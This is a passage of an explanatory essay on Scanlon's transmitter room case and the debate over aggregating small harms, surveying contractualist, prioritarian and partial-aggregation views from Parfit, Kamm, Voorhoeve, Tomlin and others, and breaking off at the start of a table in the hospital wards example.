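# Scanlon's transmitter room case and the aggregation of small harms

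## What is the transmitter room case, and why does Scanlon say to rescue Jones at once?

The transmitter room case is a thought experiment in moral philosophy about whether small losses to a great many people can outweigh the severe suffering of one. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon introduced it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the book in which he set out his theory of right and wrong. It has become a standard test for views about aggregation, which means adding up the gains or losses of different people so that many smaller ones can together outweigh a larger one. Utilitarians aggregate because they hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being in total. Scanlon used the case to argue that this leads them to wrong conclusions.

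### The case

In Scanlon's case, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and his arm is trapped under electrical equipment. Nobody can free him without switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. The station is showing a World Cup match to a large audience, with an hour left to play. Waiting would not make his injury worse, but his hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. The question is whether to rescue him now or wait until the match ends.

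The details keep the comparison simple. Jones's injury is stable, so waiting would mean an hour of agony but would not endanger his hand or his life. Each viewer would miss fifteen minutes of football if he were rescued at once. When Bertram (2006) posted the passage on the blog Crooked Timber, in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, a reader pointed out that rescue spares Jones a harm while the viewers only miss a benefit, so people who think harms matter more than benefits might side with Jones for that reason alone. Other writers avoid the problem by replacing the missed football with mild headaches.

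Scanlon's answer is to rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. Munoz-Dardé (2005), in *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons*, imagines an audience of a hundred million and reports that most of us would still interrupt the match. A utilitarian can agree. Suppose Jones's hour is as bad as ten billion missed quarter-hours. Then a utilitarian would also stop the broadcast for any audience the Earth could supply, and would let it continue only if more than ten billion people were watching. Scanlon's conclusion is stronger, because he thinks no audience is large enough to justify making Jones wait. The case is therefore evidence against adding up losses only for a reader who would rescue Jones at every size of audience, including sizes nobody can picture.

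Munoz-Dardé also gives a reason for caution about the intuition, using an imagined disease that kills one teenager in every hundred million. We could find a cure only by spending on it everything that now goes to education, the arts and the humanities. The ratio is the same as in Jones's case, yet many people hesitate to close the schools. Losing an education is far worse than missing part of a match, which may explain their hesitation. But then the reaction to Jones may depend on how little the viewers lose, rather than on a general objection to counting how many people are affected.

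### Contractualism and the comparison with each viewer

Scanlon derives the verdict from contractualism, his theory that an act is wrong if it is ruled out by principles that no one could reasonably reject. The theory is based on the idea that we owe other people a justification for how we treat them, one that each of them could accept. Having some objection to a principle is not enough to make rejecting it reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that if a principle burdens me, but every alternative would burden somebody else more heavily, my burden gives me no ground for rejecting it.

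The answer then depends on what counts as an objection. Scanlon admits only reasons that a person has on her own behalf, so an objection to a principle must rest on what the principle means for a single person, not for a group. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, named this rule the individualist restriction. The objection need not concern the person's well-being, since she may also object that a principle treats her unfairly or with disrespect.

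One principle permits rescuers to leave a person in Jones's position where he is until the broadcast ends. Another requires them to cut the transmission immediately. Jones objects to the permissive principle because it would cause him an hour of extreme pain. A viewer objects to the strict principle because she would miss fifteen minutes of the match. Her objection is real but far weaker than his, and she could avoid her loss only by leaving him with a much greater one, so she cannot reasonably reject the strict principle. Every other viewer stands to lose the same fifteen minutes, and none of them can add another viewer's loss to their own, because it is not theirs. The comparison with Jones therefore comes out the same for each viewer, even if there are a hundred million of them. Since Jones can reasonably reject the permissive principle and no viewer can reasonably reject the strict one,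 it is wrong to wait.

Philosophers call this method pairwise comparison because it compares one person's claim, meaning her moral call to be helped, with one other person's claim at a time. Let *J* be the strength of Jones's claim, *v* the strength of each viewer's claim, and *n* the number of viewers. Someone who aggregates compares *J* with *n* × *v*, which exceeds *J* once *n* is large enough. Someone using the pairwise method compares *J* with the strength of the strongest single claim on the other side, which is *v* however many people are watching.

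Apart from its giving the right answer here, Scanlon's reason for accepting the restriction is that the sum of the viewers' pleasures has "no justificatory weight", since no individual enjoys it. Suikkanen (2004) explains in *What We Owe to Many* that nobody undergoes the disappointment of the whole audience, so nobody could put that disappointment to Jones as a reason for leaving him there. The argument builds on John Rawls's complaint that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons by treating losses to some as if gains to others made up for them. It is compatible with thinking that the total matters in some way. Zhang (2024) observes in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that a person can grant that favoring the many would produce more well-being and still deny that this alone settles what is right.

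### Three views about adding

A utilitarian who would leave Jones in pain for a big enough audience accepts full aggregation, the view that enough harms, however small, can always outweigh one great harm. Pure pairwise comparison leads to anti-aggregation, the view that the strongest individual claim wins, however many weaker claims oppose it. Many philosophers find both views too extreme and hold partial aggregation, which Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, calls limited aggregation. On this view, lesser harms can outweigh a greater one only if they are serious enough compared with it.

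Anti-aggregation and partial aggregation both support rescuing Jones, but they differ over whether to save one person from death or a thousand others from paralysis. A strict anti-aggregationist must save the one life, since death is worse for a person than paralysis. A partial aggregationist can prevent the thousand cases of paralysis and still refuse to let someone die to prevent any number of headaches. The verdict on Jones therefore cannot show that adding harms across people is always a mistake. Parfit notes that Scanlon's own position in 1998 was less strict, since Scanlon let numbers break ties between equal burdens and suggested, in a passage on which harms are "relevant" to one another, that numbers also count when one burden is not much smaller than another.

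### The price: five swimmers against one

Scanlon needed the qualification about ties because the individualist restriction causes trouble in cases where adding up harms seems plainly right. Suppose five swimmers are stranded on one rock and a sixth on another, the tide is rising, and a boat can reach only one rock in time. Almost everyone thinks the boat should go to the five. Yet each of the six faces death, so every pairwise comparison is a tie, and the restriction bars the five from combining their objections. The reasoning for rescuing Jones therefore seems to permit the rescuer to save the one instead.

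Some philosophers accept that result. In 1967, Elizabeth Anscombe described a doctor whose supply of a drug could save either one patient or five, and asked who would be wronged if the doctor gave it all to the one. None of the five could say that the drug was owed to him in particular, and it would not be wasted. John Taurek argued in 1977 that the rescuer should toss a coin. On Taurek's view, as Otsuka (2000) summarizes it in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, we show each person equal concern and respect only by giving each an equal and positive chance, and a rule of saving the greater number gives the lone swimmer no chance. A coin toss gives all six an even chance. It also lowers the expected number of survivors from five to three, but Taurek holds that the lower total is not a loss to anyone.

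Scanlon wanted to resist Taurek without adding claims together, so he adapted an argument from the American philosopher Frances Kamm. If A is on one rock and B is on the other, their claims are equal, and the rescuer may save either. Suppose C is then added next to B. If the rescuer may still save A, C's presence makes no difference to what the rescuer must do. C can object on her own behalf that her life is not being given the same moral significance as the other two. To give it that significance, the rescuer must let C break the tie, and so must save B and C.

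Otsuka objected that this brings the combined claims of a group back in. C's claim alone only ties with A's, just as B's did. It outweighs A's only when combined with B's, and no single person has that combined claim. This matters because if C may rely on B's presence to defeat A, it is unclear why a viewer may not rely on the presence of the other viewers to defeat Jones.

Suikkanen answers that no claims are added together, because A's and B's claims neutralize each other, C's is left over, and B is lucky to be in the same place as C. But pairwise comparison gives no reason why A's claim, once matched with B's, cannot also be weighed against C's. Suikkanen also thinks the tie-breaking argument fails, but for a different reason. If the right option is the one that leaves the strongest individual complaint as small as possible, we should toss a coin, because a person who gets an even chance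 has less to complain of than a person left to certain death. He finds the coin toss so clearly wrong that he looks for another contractualist argument for saving the many. Zhang points out a further gap in Scanlon's argument. C's presence would also make a difference in a weighted lottery, for example by raising her rock's chance of rescue from one half to two thirds, so the demand that she make a difference does not establish a duty to save the larger group outright.

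A later paper, Otsuka's *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, shows that pairwise comparison can produce circular preferences even where the claims are unequal. Four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and a rescuer has three pills. For each of the first three people, one pill restores both arms and extra pills do nothing. For the fourth, each pill restores one more limb, up to three. Suppose the rescuer plans to give all three pills to the fourth person. If one pill goes to someone else instead, the fourth person loses one limb and the other person gains two, so the rescuer should move it. The same reasoning applies to the second and third pills, which leaves one pill for each of the first three people. But the fourth person would gain three limbs under the original plan, while no one else would lose more than two, so by pairwise comparison the rescuer should give all the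 pills back to the fourth person, which completes the circle. Otsuka notes that this threatens Scanlon's view as well as Taurek's. The example involves only four people and three pills, so our poor grasp of very large numbers can't explain the result.

Zhang (2024) tries to make numbers count using only complaints that individuals can raise for themselves. If a rescuer saves A instead of B and one other person, he treats A's life as worth the loss of two others. B can then ask why he will not save her when only one person would be lost, and his refusal denies her equal consideration. Zhang adds that a person facing a mild headache can make no such complaint against someone facing death, because in that conflict the headache provides no reason at all.

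Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, now accepts Otsuka's objection and says it was a mistake to bar aggregation altogether. He still requires that whoever rejects a principle do so for reasons of her own, but he now thinks she must take account of everyone's reasons on the other side, not just the strongest. The lone swimmer who wants to reject a principle of saving the five therefore faces five reasons as strong as his own, which counterbalances only one of them. Any one of the five, however, can reject a principle that lets the rescuer go to the lone swimmer. Her rejection means that he dies, but it also saves her four companions, whose reasons more than counterbalance his. Their reasons reduce the overall burden that her objection places on other people, but don't make the objection itself stronger.

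The argument as it stands covers only equal harms, but it also complicates the original treatment of Jones. If a person must consider all the reasons against her, the number of viewers is no longer automatically irrelevant, and Scanlon needs a separate justification for setting their losses aside. Parfit had already argued that utilitarians go wrong by ignoring how benefits and burdens are distributed between people, not by adding them together.

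## Can the verdict be explained while still adding up everyone's losses?

Derek Parfit thought it could. In a reply to Scanlon in 2003, and again in *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that we should rescue Jones because an hour of electric shocks would leave him so much worse off than the people watching football. His explanation relies on the priority view, which holds that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. Someone who accepts this view still adds up everyone's losses, but gives extra weight to the losses of people who are badly off, so Jones's loss counts for a great deal.

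### Parfit's Cases Three and Four

Scanlon and Parfit both recommend the rescue, so Parfit needed other cases to show which explanation is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of them. In Case Three, a person called Blue faces 100 days of pain, and some number of other people face 10 days each. We can spare Blue all of her pain or the others all of theirs. A utilitarian would treat the others once there are more than ten of them. Parfit expected most readers to treat Blue, and he allowed that we might do so however many others there were. Pairwise comparison supports treating Blue because 100 days is more than 10. The priority view also supports treating her, at least up to a fairly large number of others, because she is so much worse off.

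In Case Four, everyone faces 100 days of pain. We can relieve Blue of all 100 days, or relieve everyone, including Blue, of 10 days each. If we help everyone, Blue suffers 90 days of pain that we could have prevented, whereas if we help only Blue, each of the others suffers 10 such days. Blue therefore has the strongest individual objection, so under the individualist restriction we should help only her, even if a million other people would go without relief. Parfit called this conclusion clearly false.

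A simple formula illustrates how the priority view separates the two cases. Suppose that the badness of a person's pain is the square of the number of days it lasts, so that each extra day adds more badness for someone who already faces many. In Case Three, curing Blue removes 100² = 10,000 units of badness, and curing one of the others removes 10² = 100. In Case Four, curing Blue still removes 10,000, but cutting another person's pain from 100 days to 90 removes 100² − 90² = 1,900, so the same ten days of relief count for nineteen times as much as in Case Three. The table gives the smallest number of other people whose relief would outweigh curing Blue.

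| Method | Case Three | Case Four |
|---|---|---|
| Adding days of pain | 11 | 10 |
| Adding with priority (squares) | 101 | 5 |
| Pairwise comparison | No number | No number |

Priority would not give Parfit the answer he wanted in Case Four unless he also added people's claims together. If we help everyone, Blue is left with 90 days of pain, which is 8,100 units on the same scale, while nobody else can claim more than 1,900. Blue would still win every one-to-one comparison. The others prevail only if they can combine their claims, which is why Parfit urged Scanlon to drop the individualist restriction. Parfit (2017) gave a similar argument in *Responses*, a later reply to critics. He imagined doctors who can give one person twenty more years of life or give five more years to each of a thousand others. He thought that the thousand could object together to losing 5,000 years.

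A contractualist can accept the verdict that we should help only Blue. Some do so because they think only the individualist restriction keeps contractualism from becoming as demanding as utilitarianism. Parfit replied that the theory would remain distinct without the restriction, since contractualists could still hold that people have stronger grounds for rejecting a principle the worse off they are. He also granted that such cases are uncommon, because everyone must start out equally badly off and one person must stand to gain far more than the rest.

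Parfit's explanation has trouble if Jones is not the worst-off person. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, note that Scanlon would stop the shocks whether or not Jones is the worst off. If the viewers were all seriously ill and in even greater pain than Jones, and the match were a small comfort to them, the priority view would favor the viewers. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, thinks Parfit could comfortably accept this, because small improvements for billions of worse-off people should come before great relief for one better-off person.

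Parfit's explanation also depends on whether "worse off" refers to a moment or to a whole life. Jones is in a terrible state during the shocks, but if the rest of his life has gone well, he may be better off overall than many of the viewers. A priority view about whole lives would then give him no extra weight, so Parfit's explanation works best if priority depends on how people are faring at the time. Chappell points out that this version has an awkward consequence. If Joe can give himself either a small benefit when he is badly off or a larger one when he is doing well, it may favor the small benefit, even though the larger one would be better for him and nobody else is affected.

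### How much priority would Jones need?

Let *J* be the size of Jones's loss, *v* the size of each viewer's loss, and *w* the factor by which we multiply Jones's loss because he is badly off. The viewers outweigh him once their number is greater than *w* × *J* ÷ *v*. Suppose Jones loses 1,000,000 units of well-being and each viewer loses 1. If *w* is 1, so that his loss gets no extra weight, 1,000,001 viewers outweigh him. If *w* is 1,000, it takes just over a billion viewers, and if *w* is 10,000, it takes just over ten billion, which is more than the number of people alive. Increasing *w* raises the threshold, but it stays finite as long as *w* is finite and a viewer's loss counts for something.

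The priority view can therefore justify stopping any broadcast that people on Earth will ever watch, but it can't support Scanlon's claim that no audience could be large enough. Parfit did not want to go that far in every case. In one of his examples, doctors can either give Jack, who would die at 30, another 40 years of life, or give 5 more years to each of many people who would reach 70 anyway. He thought it fairly plausible to choose Jack over twenty or more of the others, but too extreme to choose him over a very large number.

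We could get Scanlon's result by giving the worst-off person absolute priority. A rule called leximin does this by ranking outcomes according to how the worst-off person fares and looking at the next person up only to break a tie. But under leximin, even a tiny benefit to the worst-off person comes before enormous benefits to any number of people who are better off. Fleurbaey and colleagues looked for a ranking between these extremes that would meet four conditions:

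- A gain to a very badly off person outweighs a small enough loss to each of the best-off people, however many of them there are.
- In a large enough population, big enough gains to everyone else outweigh a small enough loss to one person.
- Copying the whole population any number of times does not change which of two distributions is better.
- The ranking never goes in a circle.

They proved that no ranking meets all four conditions. In their illustration, 100 people have 0 units of benefit and 400 people have 200. Suppose that raising one poor person from 0 to 3 is worth taking 1 unit from every rich person. If we make this trade once for each poor person, each trade counts as an improvement, and the poor end up with 3 units each and the rich with 100. Now consider a population a hundredth of the size, with one poor person and four rich ones. If we went back to the original distribution,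 the poor person would lose 3 units and each rich person would gain 100. Anyone who lets big gains outweigh a very small loss should call that an improvement. The copying condition makes it an improvement in the population of 500 too, so each distribution ranks above the other. Each trade resembles the rescue of Jones, since it helps one badly off person by imposing a small loss on each of many others.

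The solutions that Fleurbaey and colleagues examine all have drawbacks, and they endorse none of them. We could give each person twice the weight of the next better-off person, so that the worst-off person's weight exceeds everyone else's combined. But then copying the population can reverse the ranking of two distributions. A distribution of 3 and 10 beats one of 5 and 5 by 16 points to 15, yet if we double both populations, the equal distribution wins by 75 to 66. We could instead give absolute priority to people below a poverty line, but then a tiny gain to one person just below the line would justify bringing everyone else down from affluence to the line itself.

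The four conditions concern which outcomes are better. The same authors prove a parallel result about which acts are permissible, assuming that every choice includes at least one permissible act, so denying that we must always bring about the best outcome doesn't remove the difficulty. Consequentialists think that we must, but they don't have to be utilitarians. A consequentialist who ranked outcomes by leximin would rescue Jones however large the audience, provided that nobody else was as badly off. So even if Scanlon is right about Jones, the case counts against a particular way of ranking outcomes, not against consequentialism itself.

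### Does adding ignore the separateness of persons?

Scanlon thought that adding up losses gives the wrong answer about Jones. He also thought that the viewers' total loss could not justify anything to Jones, because nobody suffers it. Chappell argues that we can add up people's interests and still respect them as separate people. He thinks the mistake is to treat their interests as fungible, or replaceable without regret, like banknotes. A utilitarian can care about each person's welfare separately. If she leaves Jones in pain for the sake of a vast audience, she fails to get something she wanted for its own sake and has reason to regret it.

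Chappell answers the charge that a utilitarian must see Jones as just a container for well-being. The argument is a weaker reply to Scanlon, who wanted a justification that Jones could accept for himself. Jones could believe that the rescuer regretted leaving him there and still ask why he should bear so much pain when no viewer would lose more than fifteen minutes of a match.

### How reliable is the intuition?

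If adding with priority gives the right answer for every realistic audience, a defender can try to explain away our reaction to the unrealistic ones, as Chappell does. He notes that we respond in much the same way to a million people, a billion, or a googolplex, a number with too many digits to write down. These numbers differ immensely, so he thinks we should not trust an intuition that barely changes from one to the next. At that scale we may do better to rely on a theory tested on smaller cases.

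This is a good reason to give little weight to a gut reaction about trillions of viewers. But it doesn't show that the viewers' losses add up, and someone who uses pairwise comparison doesn't need to picture the crowd. She compares Jones with one viewer and argues that the comparison comes out the same for every other viewer. The intuitions behind the priority view may be unreliable too. Chappell cites work by Greene and Baron (2001) which suggests that people think of "units of well-being" as if they were money. An extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one, but a unit of well-being is by definition the same benefit to both.

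The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve thinks the question remains open. In *Balancing small against large burdens* (2018), he finds some evidence that a sizable share of the public would save a life before curing any number of minor ailments. He offers one explanation that would discredit this opinion and another that would vindicate it, and argues that better surveys, together with moral argument, could help us choose between them.

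The objection that the viewers lose only a pleasure, while Jones suffers a harm, does not depend on how many viewers there are. Parfit's Case Three avoids this objection because there is pain on both sides, and Parfit still expected most people to treat Blue.

It is also unclear how many people agree with Scanlon about Jones. Bertram doubted that the verdict is widely shared. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, calls the empirical research limited, though she cites a survey by Voorhoeve in which a substantial majority shared the intuitions behind partial aggregation.

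The most useful evidence comes from *How do people balance death against lesser burdens?* (Luptakova and Voorhoeve 2023), a later survey of a representative sample of 389 people in the UK. It tests two principles common in health policy. Under these principles, the group with the more severe condition takes priority when two groups are the same size, but enough minor burdens can outweigh a death when the groups differ in size. The survey used dilemmas designed to avoid the problematic framing of earlier studies. Luptakova and Voorhoeve were surprised that 44 percent of respondents did not always favor the more severely burdened group. In the abstract of a talk on the survey, they reported that partial aggregation was much more popular than full aggregation among the other respondents.

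These findings give some support to people who think that minor harms cannot add up to outweigh a death. But 44 percent of the sample is about 170 people, and their answers conflict with a principle that Scanlon and the utilitarians both accept, that if we can help only one of two people, we should, other things being equal, help the one with more to lose. The survey also concerned death, whereas Jones faces an hour of pain with no lasting damage. Someone could think that no number of headaches outweighs a death and still let Jones wait if the audience is large enough.

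### What Scanlon now keeps and gives up

Scanlon had doubts about his treatment of numbers soon after the book came out. Zhang quotes him as calling it, in 2002, the part "that seemed to me least satisfactory". In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, presented at New York University in October 2025, Scanlon says that his formulation of contractualism has serious problems, although he does not regret proposing it.

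One challenge he takes up is what Parfit called the Greater Burden Claim, which says that you cannot reasonably reject a principle for burdening you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Parfit thought this claim made Scanlon's theory far too demanding. In his example, Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Most of us think Grey may keep his organ, but Parfit argued that White could reasonably reject a principle that lets Grey keep it.

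Scanlon denies that he is committed to this. He says that Parfit looks only at what Grey and White gain or lose on one occasion, when we should ask what it would be like to live under the principle. If people had to give up an organ whenever someone else would benefit more from it, White could keep his new organ only until such a person came along. Everyone is a possible donor as well as a possible recipient, and has reason to want secure possession of their own body. Scanlon therefore thinks White's objection is too weak, though he admits that others may disagree. He also admits that it seems clearer that Grey may keep his organ than that the reasons against the principle outweigh the reasons for it. His reply is compatible with rescuing Jones, since people could easily live with a principle that occasionally interrupted their television.

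Scanlon concedes more about aggregation. He now thinks that his old rule of considering only the strongest opposing reason conflicted with contractualism itself, which requires us to take everyone's reasons into account. But he still requires a person's grounds for rejecting a principle to be her own, and this makes his theory asymmetrical. Many people's lesser burdens can together make it unreasonable for someone to reject a principle, but they cannot together give anyone a ground for rejecting one.

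With this change, Scanlon could perhaps accept Parfit's answer in Case Four. Blue would have to consider the ten extra days of pain that each of the others would suffer if we helped only her, and with enough people those days might outweigh her 90. Scanlon does not work out such cases. He says we would first need to know how many lesser burdens counterbalance a greater one, such as how many cases of paraplegia counterbalance a death. He knows of no satisfactory general account of this. He moves toward Parfit on priority, since he is inclined to agree that a person's reason for wanting relief can be stronger if she would be very badly off without it.

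Scanlon still thinks we should rescue Jones at once, but he now needs a different justification for setting aside the viewers' losses. He says reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision, and that the viewers' reasons are not relevant.

Scanlon begins with the television company having led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, and perhaps even having charged them for it. He compares this to a promise that we may break to help someone in serious need. Jones's pain is clearly a sufficient reason to disappoint the viewers, so the company's obligation to them lapses, and nothing remains to add up. If the company only needed to do routine maintenance, its obligation would stand, and it should choose a time when few people were watching. Scanlon then considers viewers who were promised nothing. He thinks that if even a promised broadcast gives viewers no claim against Jones, the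 brief enjoyment of these other viewers gives them none either.

Scanlon acknowledges that this is broadly a moral judgment about what we owe to one another, and that relying on it makes contractualism less powerful as an explanation. A utilitarian could fairly complain that Scanlon has assumed the point in dispute, since the case was supposed to help us decide whether the viewers' enjoyment counts against Jones's pain. Scanlon has no general account of when a reason is relevant. He holds only that relevance depends on the decision at hand and how the people involved are related, as well as on the relative seriousness of the harms.

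## Can some smaller harms outweigh a greater one while the viewers' loss cannot?

Defenders of partial aggregation want a view less strict than anti-aggregation, and they have tried to provide the general account of relevance that Scanlon lacks. Suppose we can either save one person from a hundred years of agony or save each of a million others from agony lasting one day less. An anti-aggregationist must help the one person, because her claim is stronger by a day. Yet each of the million would suffer almost as much as she would, and helping them would prevent almost a million times as much agony.

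Scanlon's 1998 remarks about "relevant" harms avoid this result. If the lesser harm is relevant to the greater one, we should consider how many people would suffer each; otherwise, we should prevent the greater harm regardless of the numbers. Tomlin says in *On Limited Aggregation* that Scanlon would find it challenging to fit this into contractualism, and the individualist restriction does seem to rule out counting people.

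Even a minor harm, such as missing part of a match, can count in some decisions. Suppose nobody is trapped, but a fault has cut off some of the viewers. An engineer who can restore the picture to either a million homes or a thousand should surely choose the million. A partial aggregationist has to explain why missing part of a match counts against another viewer's loss but not against Jones's pain.

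### Three accounts of relevance

Frances Kamm, whose tie-breaking argument Scanlon adapted, defends a Principle of Irrelevant Utilities. It holds that some gains and losses are too small to consider when other people have much more at stake. Her reason is that we would insult a dying person by weighing someone's minor complaint against his life. A rescuer who follows Kamm leaves the viewers' loss out of the decision, however many viewers there are.

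Kamm applies the idea even where the lives at stake are equal. Suppose we can save one person's life, or save another person's life and also cure a sore throat. Many people think we should toss a coin rather than choose the second person because of the sore throat. In *How to Count Sore Throats*, Bourguignon and Mossé argue that calling that choice disrespectful mostly restates this judgment, and they explain the judgment by fairness instead. Two people with equal claims are each entitled to an even chance of being saved. If we chose because of the sore throat, one of them would lose a 50 percent chance of living, and no number of sore throats could outweigh that.

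Their explanation leaves room for harms that can break a tie between two deaths but can never outweigh a death. Kamm puts paralysis of one leg in this category. The explanation also has an odd consequence. When we can save only one of a vast number of people, each person's fair chance is tiny, so perhaps a sore throat could break the tie after all. Bourguignon and Mossé note that we can avoid this by holding that a fair chance of life keeps much of its importance however small the chance.

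Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposed a fuller theory called Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete when we cannot satisfy them together.
3. A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from our help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
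5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Like Parfit, Voorhoeve gives extra weight to people who are badly off. But Parfit always counts a viewer's loss for something, whereas Voorhoeve allows it to count for nothing.

The answer then depends on which claims are "strong enough". Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test in which the person with the weaker claim must choose between protecting herself and helping a stranger who has the strongest competing claim. Morality allows her to care somewhat more about herself, and her claim is relevant if this permits her to put herself first. Paraplegia is relevant to death because someone about to become paraplegic may use her own resources to prevent it, even if a stranger will die without them. A headache is irrelevant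 to death because she may not do the same to avoid a headache.

To apply the test to Jones, imagine that one viewer has a switch at home that controls the transmitter. She may not leave him in agony for the sake of fifteen minutes of football. The same is true of every other viewer, so none of their claims is relevant and there is nothing to add up. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, suggests a reply we could give someone whose headache we leave untreated to save a life. A rescuer could similarly tell a viewer that even she, who may care more about herself than about a stranger, would have had to put Jones first, so she can hardly complain that the rescuer, who has no such reason to favor her, did the same.

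The test won't persuade a utilitarian, who agrees that Jones comes before any one viewer but denies that we should consider the viewers one at a time. John Halstead raised this objection, and Voorhoeve replies that he isn't trying to prove that we should compare people one to one. He assumes that morality includes both adding up claims and comparing them individually, and he uses the test to say when adding departs too far from the individual comparisons. That is a fair reply to the charge that the theory is ad hoc. But given his assumption, the theory can explain our verdict on Jones only if we already give individual comparisons some authority.

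Many people who know the subject hold this combination of views. Voorhoeve cites an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64 percent thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31 percent thought that neither could, and 4 percent thought that both could. People interested in the problem were probably overrepresented in the sample.

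Daniel Hausman objects that every public health system would be unacceptable under the theory, since they all treat minor ailments while some patients die for lack of treatment. Voorhoeve answers that a cold occasionally turns into a life-threatening infection, and that citizens may be willing to pay more for a system that also covers minor complaints, in which case treating them takes no resources from dying patients. The public seemed to agree with him in a case where minor and life-saving treatments did compete. In 1990, officials setting Oregon's Medicaid priorities recommended, on grounds of cost-effectiveness, putting tooth capping ahead of treatment for terminal appendicitis, and there was an outcry. The outcry fits partial aggregation, but anti-aggregationists would have objected too, as would anyone who thought the officials had undervalued a life.

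Kamm and Voorhoeve remove a trivial claim from the whole decision. Victor Tadros defends a more local view in *Localized Restricted Aggregation* (2019), on which a weak claim would normally give us a duty to help, but a much stronger competing claim defeats that duty. The weak claim therefore cannot count against the strong one, though it can still offset any other reasons we have for saving the person with the strong claim. Jones's agony defeats each viewer's claim, so Tadros can also say that we should rescue Jones however large the audience is.

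Tadros's account differs from Kamm's and Voorhoeve's if we add a second trapped worker. Suppose that he is getting equally painful shocks in another building, that we can reach only one of the two men, and that only freeing Jones would interrupt the match. For Kamm and Voorhoeve, the viewers' enjoyment still doesn't count, so we should toss a coin. On Tadros's local view, the two men's claims offset each other, and the viewers' enjoyment can break the tie. Someone who thinks that a hundred million viewers should make a difference here has a reason to prefer Tadros's view, and can still hold that we should rescue Jones in the original case.

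### A ratio, and where to set it

Partial aggregation is also called the Close Enough View. *Is close enough good enough?* (Brown 2019) surveys several formally precise versions of it and their problems. For example, a harm might count against a greater one only if it is at least some fraction ρ of the greater one's size. Suppose that death has a size of 8, paraplegia 4, the loss of a limb 2 and the loss of a finger 1, and that ρ is one quarter. A lost limb is a quarter as bad as death, so it counts, and five lost limbs outweigh a death by 10 to 8. A lost finger is only an eighth as bad as death, so no number of lost fingers can outweigh a death. But it is a quarter as bad as paraplegia, so five lost fingers outweigh one case of paraplegia. If Jones's loss is a million times as great as a viewer's, the viewers' losses don't count against his unless ρ is a millionth or less.

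A fixed ratio creates a sharp boundary. If a harm has a size of 2, five cases outweigh a death, but if its size is 1.99, a billion cases do not. Voorhoeve's test gives us a reason to draw a line somewhere, since there must be some point at which a person may no longer put herself first. It is much less clear that such a small difference in what one person may do for herself should determine whether a billion people's harms can outweigh a death. Defenders of the approach also disagree about where the line falls. Kamm doubts that paraplegia is always relevant to death, although it is Voorhoeve's main example of a relevant harm.

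The boundary also makes our choice depend on options that we won't take. Suppose we can either prevent a thousand cases of paraplegia or save a billion people from losing a finger, and that we should save the fingers. We then learn that we could save one person from death instead. The fingers no longer count, and a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, so we should now prevent the paraplegia. Critics find it strange to show respect for the dying person by helping a different group while he dies.

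Voorhoeve answers with an example about a spare room. You may keep the room empty rather than take in an asylum seeker, since taking him in would be generous but not required. Then a friend to whom you owe a favor asks to stay. You may not refuse him just to protect your privacy, but you may refuse in order to house the asylum seeker. If you would rather do the greater good once you must give up your privacy anyway, the friend's request changes what you should do, even though you reject it. But the favor changes what you owe to the friend, and it is harder to see why the dying person should care which of two other groups we help.

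### Which claim sets the standard?

So far, everyone in a group has faced the same harm. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin asks what happens when people in the same group face different harms. If a claim has to be strong enough compared with some other claim, that other claim could be the strongest on either side of the decision or the strongest on the opposing side. Tomlin calls the choice between them the anchoring problem, and he argues that both answers lead to trouble. In his examples, ten severe impairments outweigh one death and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, but mild impairments are irrelevant to death.

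Suppose that the strongest claim anywhere sets the standard for which claims count. A lifeboat crew can save a hundred people from mild impairment or ten people from severe impairment. It heads for the hundred, then learns that someone in that larger group is dying. Mild impairments now fall below the standard, so the hundred claims no longer count, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the one death. The crew must turn around because the group it was going to save includes someone in even greater need. Tomlin points out that this hardly respects the dying person.

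If the opposing side sets the standard for which claims count, the crew can keep going, but another case raises a problem. One side has a dying person and the other has ten people facing severe impairment, who narrowly win. We then add one person with a mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion such people to the other. The one person's claim counts because it is compared with severe impairments, and it may tip the balance, while the billion people's claims don't count because they are compared with a death. The rule therefore treats people with the same claim differently, and the side that gained a billion people can lose to the side that gained one. Tomlin tries two more complicated rules, which also fail, and he suspects that no rule of this kind will work.

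These cases do not affect the original verdict on Jones, because everyone on the other side of his case has the same weak claim. But they are a problem for the attempt to turn that verdict into a general theory. Steuwer therefore abandons the idea of sorting all the claims at the outset. He matches claims against one another in turn, starting with the strongest, and lets any unmatched claims decide the outcome. He also lets a person with a strong claim veto counting any claims irrelevant to hers if counting them would mean we don't save her.

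### Horton's dilemma

Matching raises another problem, because we have to decide which claims to match first. Joe Horton argued in 2018 that every version of partial aggregation faces a dilemma here. Hart (2024) restates the dilemma with hospital wards in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*. Hart's assumptions fit the sizes and the ratio of one quarter used above.

We have enough resources to help only one of two wards. East Ward has one dying man, and West Ward has 1,000 people who will each lose a finger. Lost fingers are irrelevant when weighed against death, so we choose East Ward. Before we act, 100 people facing paraplegia arrive in East Ward, and five people who will each lose a limb arrive in West Ward.

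| Harm | Size | East Ward | West Ward |
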